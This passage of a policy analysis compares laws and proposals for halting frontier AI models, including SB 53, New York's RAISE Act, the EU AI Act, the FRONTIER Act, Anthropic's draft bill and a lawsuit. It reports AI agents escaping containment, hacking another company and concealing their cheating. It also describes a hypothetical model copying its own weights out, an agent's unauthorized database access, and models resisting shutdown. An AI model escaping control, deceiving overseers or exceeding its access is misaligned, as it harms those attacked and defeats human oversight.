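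The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. On final passage, SB 1047 had won 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, so its supporters would have needed six more there. This was unusual, since 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both houses with more than two-thirds support (CalMatters, 2024). Even so, legislators had not overridden a governor since 1979. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, attributed this to party loyalty and to legislators' fear that an angry governor would veto more of their bills. Wiener, speaking about a drug-pricing bill that Newsom had also vetoed, said the legislature should be willing to use its power from time to time, but that in Sacramento overrides "just don't happen".

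## Halt powers in the laws and bills that followed

After the veto, California and New York each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. As those laws now stand, neither requires developers to be able to shut a model down, and neither expressly lets an official or a court order a shutdown. Rival 2026 proposals in Congress would let a cabinet secretary, a judge or a new federal agency order a halt. The table compares these measures with the European Union's AI Act and with a lawsuit that seeks to stop frontier AI development without any new law.

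| Measure | Must the developer be able to stop its model? | Can an official order a stop? | Can a court? | Trigger | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | No | No | Only indirectly | Breaking the law's duties | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, as signed in December 2025 | No | No | Yes | A violation, such as releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million |
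| RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | No | No | Only indirectly | Breaking the law's duties | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Not expressly | Yes, the European Commission | Courts can review the Commission's decision | The Commission finds a stop necessary and appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Not expressly | Yes, the Secretary of Commerce | Courts can enforce or review the order | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison |
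| Anthropic's draft bill | Unclear | No | Yes, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Contempt of court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed | Development is banned | A new agency would enforce the ban | Courts would try violators | Superintelligence, or a trait that could lead to it | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| Lawsuit of November 2026 | No | No | Yes, if the plaintiffs win | An unlawful or unfair business practice | Contempt of court |

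### California's SB 53

Scott Wiener's next AI safety bill kept most of SB 1047's disclosure rules and dropped its rules about stopping a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as SB 1047 did, but has no minimum training cost. Its main duties apply to *large frontier developers*, those that have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which closely resembles SB 1047's safety and security protocol. SB 53 also kept incident reporting, whistleblower protections, a plan for CalCompute and the exception for conflicts with federal contracts.

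SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability, written conditions for a full shutdown, and yearly audits. It also left out the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the duties of cloud companies, and the Board of Frontier Models. It provides for injunctions only to protect employees who report dangers.

These choices followed a report by the expert group Newsom had appointed. The report strongly emphasized transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests it "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener to put its findings into his bill. SB 53's own findings credit the group with "sound principles" and recommend public disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They list loss of control among the catastrophic risks of AI but do not mention the ability to stop a model.

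SB 53 did less to address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 selected models by their size. It keeps the same threshold for computing operations and makes it harder to update, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. Legislators added a finding that small models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need another law. Newsom signed the bill anyway, perhaps because he minded size thresholds less when the duties attached to them were lighter.

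### A runaway model under SB 53

Suppose again that a model copies its own weights to an outside server and the company keeps it running, but nobody has been hurt yet. SB 1047 would have required the company to tell the attorney general within 72 hours. Under SB 53, the company might not have to tell anyone, because stolen weights and loss of control are reportable only if they cause death or bodily injury. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm.

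SB 53 requires a developer to report within 15 days if a model deceives it to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no one is injured. This does not apply to tests designed to bring out such behaviour.

An attack in July 2026 shows that a developer's duty to report can depend on this category. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand agents took part and tried to hide their cheating. If nobody was injured, OpenAI's duty to report the attack under SB 53 would have depended mainly on whether this deception met the legal test. The agents' concealment was a reason to think it did, but OpenAI could have pointed out that they were taking part in a safety exercise.

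SB 53 can still lead to a halt, but only indirectly. It requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to withdraw a model after a certain test result and breaks that promise, the attorney general can seek a penalty. SB 53 also leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the attorney general could probably seek an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law requiring the developer to keep its promise. The injunction would depend on the framework containing such a promise.

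The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that could owe it. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Smaller frontier developers have to publish reports on their models and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

The public has had little official information about how SB 53 is working, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required, which OpenAI denied. Only the attorney general could have sued for a penalty, and winning would not necessarily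 have taken the model off the market.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to adopting a halt power. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The act originally used SB 1047's two main thresholds, for training operations and computing costs, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. It did not require a shutdown capability, but it banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the state attorney general seek injunctions. A court could therefore have ordered a developer to withdraw a dangerous model before it hurt anyone, much as under the final version of SB 1047.

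Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity". Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry. Both explanations may be right. The ban on release was one of the least specific parts of the act, because it depended on which risks a court would consider unreasonable.

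Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced much of the act with provisions modelled on SB 53 and removed the ban on release. They also replaced the threshold based on computing costs with a revenue threshold of $500 million. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's law still differs from California's in a few important ways. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the act and enforce some of its provisions, according to Davis Polk. This office will be the closest equivalent in either state to SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, but it has no express power to order a halt.

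Under another state law, New York's attorney general can seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly act illegally. This is an indirect way to get a halt like the one in California, though a single broken promise might not be enough. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois legislators have since passed a third bill of this kind, SB 315. It differs from the other two mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

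### The European Commission's power

Unlike the American states' laws, the EU's AI Act lets an official body, the European Commission, request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks). The Commission has had this power, under Article 93, since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses its request up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not need a judge's permission first, though the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

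The Commission can also settle a case without a recall. It may first hold talks with the company, and if the company offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers models on the European market. It would probably not let the Commission stop a training run or a model that a company uses only for its own research, though a full shutdown under SB 1047 would have included both. A model withdrawn in Europe could also keep running elsewhere.

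### The FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to restrict AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would prohibit the release of advanced systems whose developers did not comply with a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill would also require the programme to develop options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Neither bill is well suited to an emergency involving a model that is already running.

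The main AI safety bill in Congress would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power is in section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is mostly about safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the power "a unique provision". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

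The process would have three steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.

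A provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the Secretary issued a final order on the last day, the halt on the model could last 135 days (45 + 90) before the first renewal.

A company could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire instead, the company could lose the use of its main model for 45 days without a judge ruling on whether the evidence justified the order. A federal court in Washington could overturn an arbitrary or unlawful final order, but filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order.

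#### What the Secretary would have to find

The bill's trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk", is looser than it sounds. The bill defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, the risk must exist now or be about to arise, but the disaster itself could be years away. A court might require more urgency, because the word "imminent" would otherwise add very little. But the text would let a determined Secretary act early.

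The company whose model copied itself would have to tell the Commerce Department even if nobody had been hurt. The Secretary could that same day order the company to stop running the model if it seemed capable of contributing to a disaster. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would first have had to prove a violation and persuade a judge.

An order under the FRONTIER Act would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. SB 1047 would not have covered most of those later models. But the order would bind only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly acted with them. Anyone else could keep running a downloaded copy, which was also one of SB 1047's main limits. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so the bill would not cover smaller models even if they proved dangerous.

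#### An order without a required switch

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) lists no duty to build a shutdown capability. Each order would include a deadline, but the bill would not ensure in advance that a company could meet it. The penalties might persuade companies to prepare anyway, since missing the deadline by 10 days could cost $100 million and a person who wilfully defied the order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

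The Secretary would also need staff who could recognize a dangerous model. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security only in a single line of its definitions, a weakness that the commentary *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes. Private evaluators would do some of the work. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary.

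The bill would also remove some powers. Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. The bill's list of restricted subjects does not include shutdown capability, so a state could argue that it was still free to require it.

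LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department could block a model under the bill only by petitioning a federal court. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model.

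The draft fits the position Anthropic took on SB 1047 in July 2024, when the company opposed most enforcement before harm had occurred but made an exception for imminent catastrophes.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who had explained SB 1047's August amendments for one of its sponsors and now works for Encode, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, because the department would have to prove the danger to win, but an instruction to weigh only the harm from an order could still decide a close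 case.

There is a good argument for involving a judge early. The FRONTIER Act would let one political appointee stop a company's main product for weeks before any court examined the evidence. A government could use that power to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thinks this worry shaped the draft, because a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic.

The disadvantage of requiring a judge's approval is delay. Even if the judge acted quickly, the department would first have to prepare a detailed case about a technology that its developer understands far better. One compromise would be to let the Secretary halt a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for a longer halt. That would leave time to stop a fast-moving danger without letting an unjustified order last 45 days.

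Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder for courts to halt a model than it is under existing law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Cimino added that the draft left out some ideas Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because the company was still working out how to write them.

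### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which is much broader than an emergency power. It would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, defined partly as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had started work and set safety rules.

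The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities from other models, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands. SB 1047 was written on the assumption that a developer with the right preparation could stop any model it controlled, while this bill also covers models that might resist being stopped.

The bill's main weakness is the breadth of its ban, which also covers any system with a "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first trait on the list is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that current models could already "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would outlaw systems that companies use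 today.

Reason treats this as a flaw, but the sponsors may partly intend it, since they also want a pause. The two provisions do not fit together well. The pause would end once the agency had set its rules, but the ban on precursor traits would apparently continue, so companies might wait for rules on systems that remained illegal.

The ban also covers possession, so anyone who kept a copy of a downloadable model with one of the listed traits could be breaking the law. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

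Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that this "skinny bill" would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. Legislators would still have to define the term, which the September bill uses only once and leaves undefined. AI already helps with so much ordinary programming that it would be hard to say where self-improvement begins.

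### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sought a halt in court without waiting for legislators. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, writes that the groups want a San Francisco judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models. An order limited to new models would leave existing ones running, unlike a full shutdown.

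The groups are suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers both unfair and unlawful business practices and allows suits by private plaintiffs as well as the attorney general. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies cannot control their systems. It cites the July attack and other incidents, including an AI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also cites the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly".

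These warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew about the risks, but they do not show that developing AI is illegal. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the complaint calls unlawful include recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence, but no California statute expressly prohibits either. The groups' argument about the incidents is simpler, because breaking into another organization's computers can be a crime. But a judge who accepted that argument might order better containment instead of an end to development.

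A private plaintiff under this law must also have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court has allowed an organization to meet that requirement by showing that it spent resources responding to the practice, so the groups may be able to meet it. If they seek an order before trial, they will not get the presumption of public harm that a government would. California courts also sometimes refuse to use this law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, and whether to stop an industry's research is clearly such a question.

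As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

The federal bills could determine whether such lawsuits remain possible. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that apply to businesses in general, which probably include the Unfair Competition Law. Anthropic's draft, as Hashim describes it, would stop state courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. If it had been in force, it might have blocked much of this lawsuit.

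### Public worry and support for a halt

Polls since 2024 have found widespread worry about AI, but people who worry about it may not want the government to have the power to stop it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 50 percent of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The question did not mention any policy.

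In a Gallup poll from the spring of 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. People who accept slower development for the sake of safety might still object if an official switched off a product they used every day.

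The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, came closer to asking about a halt in its survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. A combined 64 percent thought either that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed. The question concerned a future technology, so respondents did not have to consider giving up anything they already had.

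None of these questions specified who would order a halt or how close the danger would have to be. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly on these two points.
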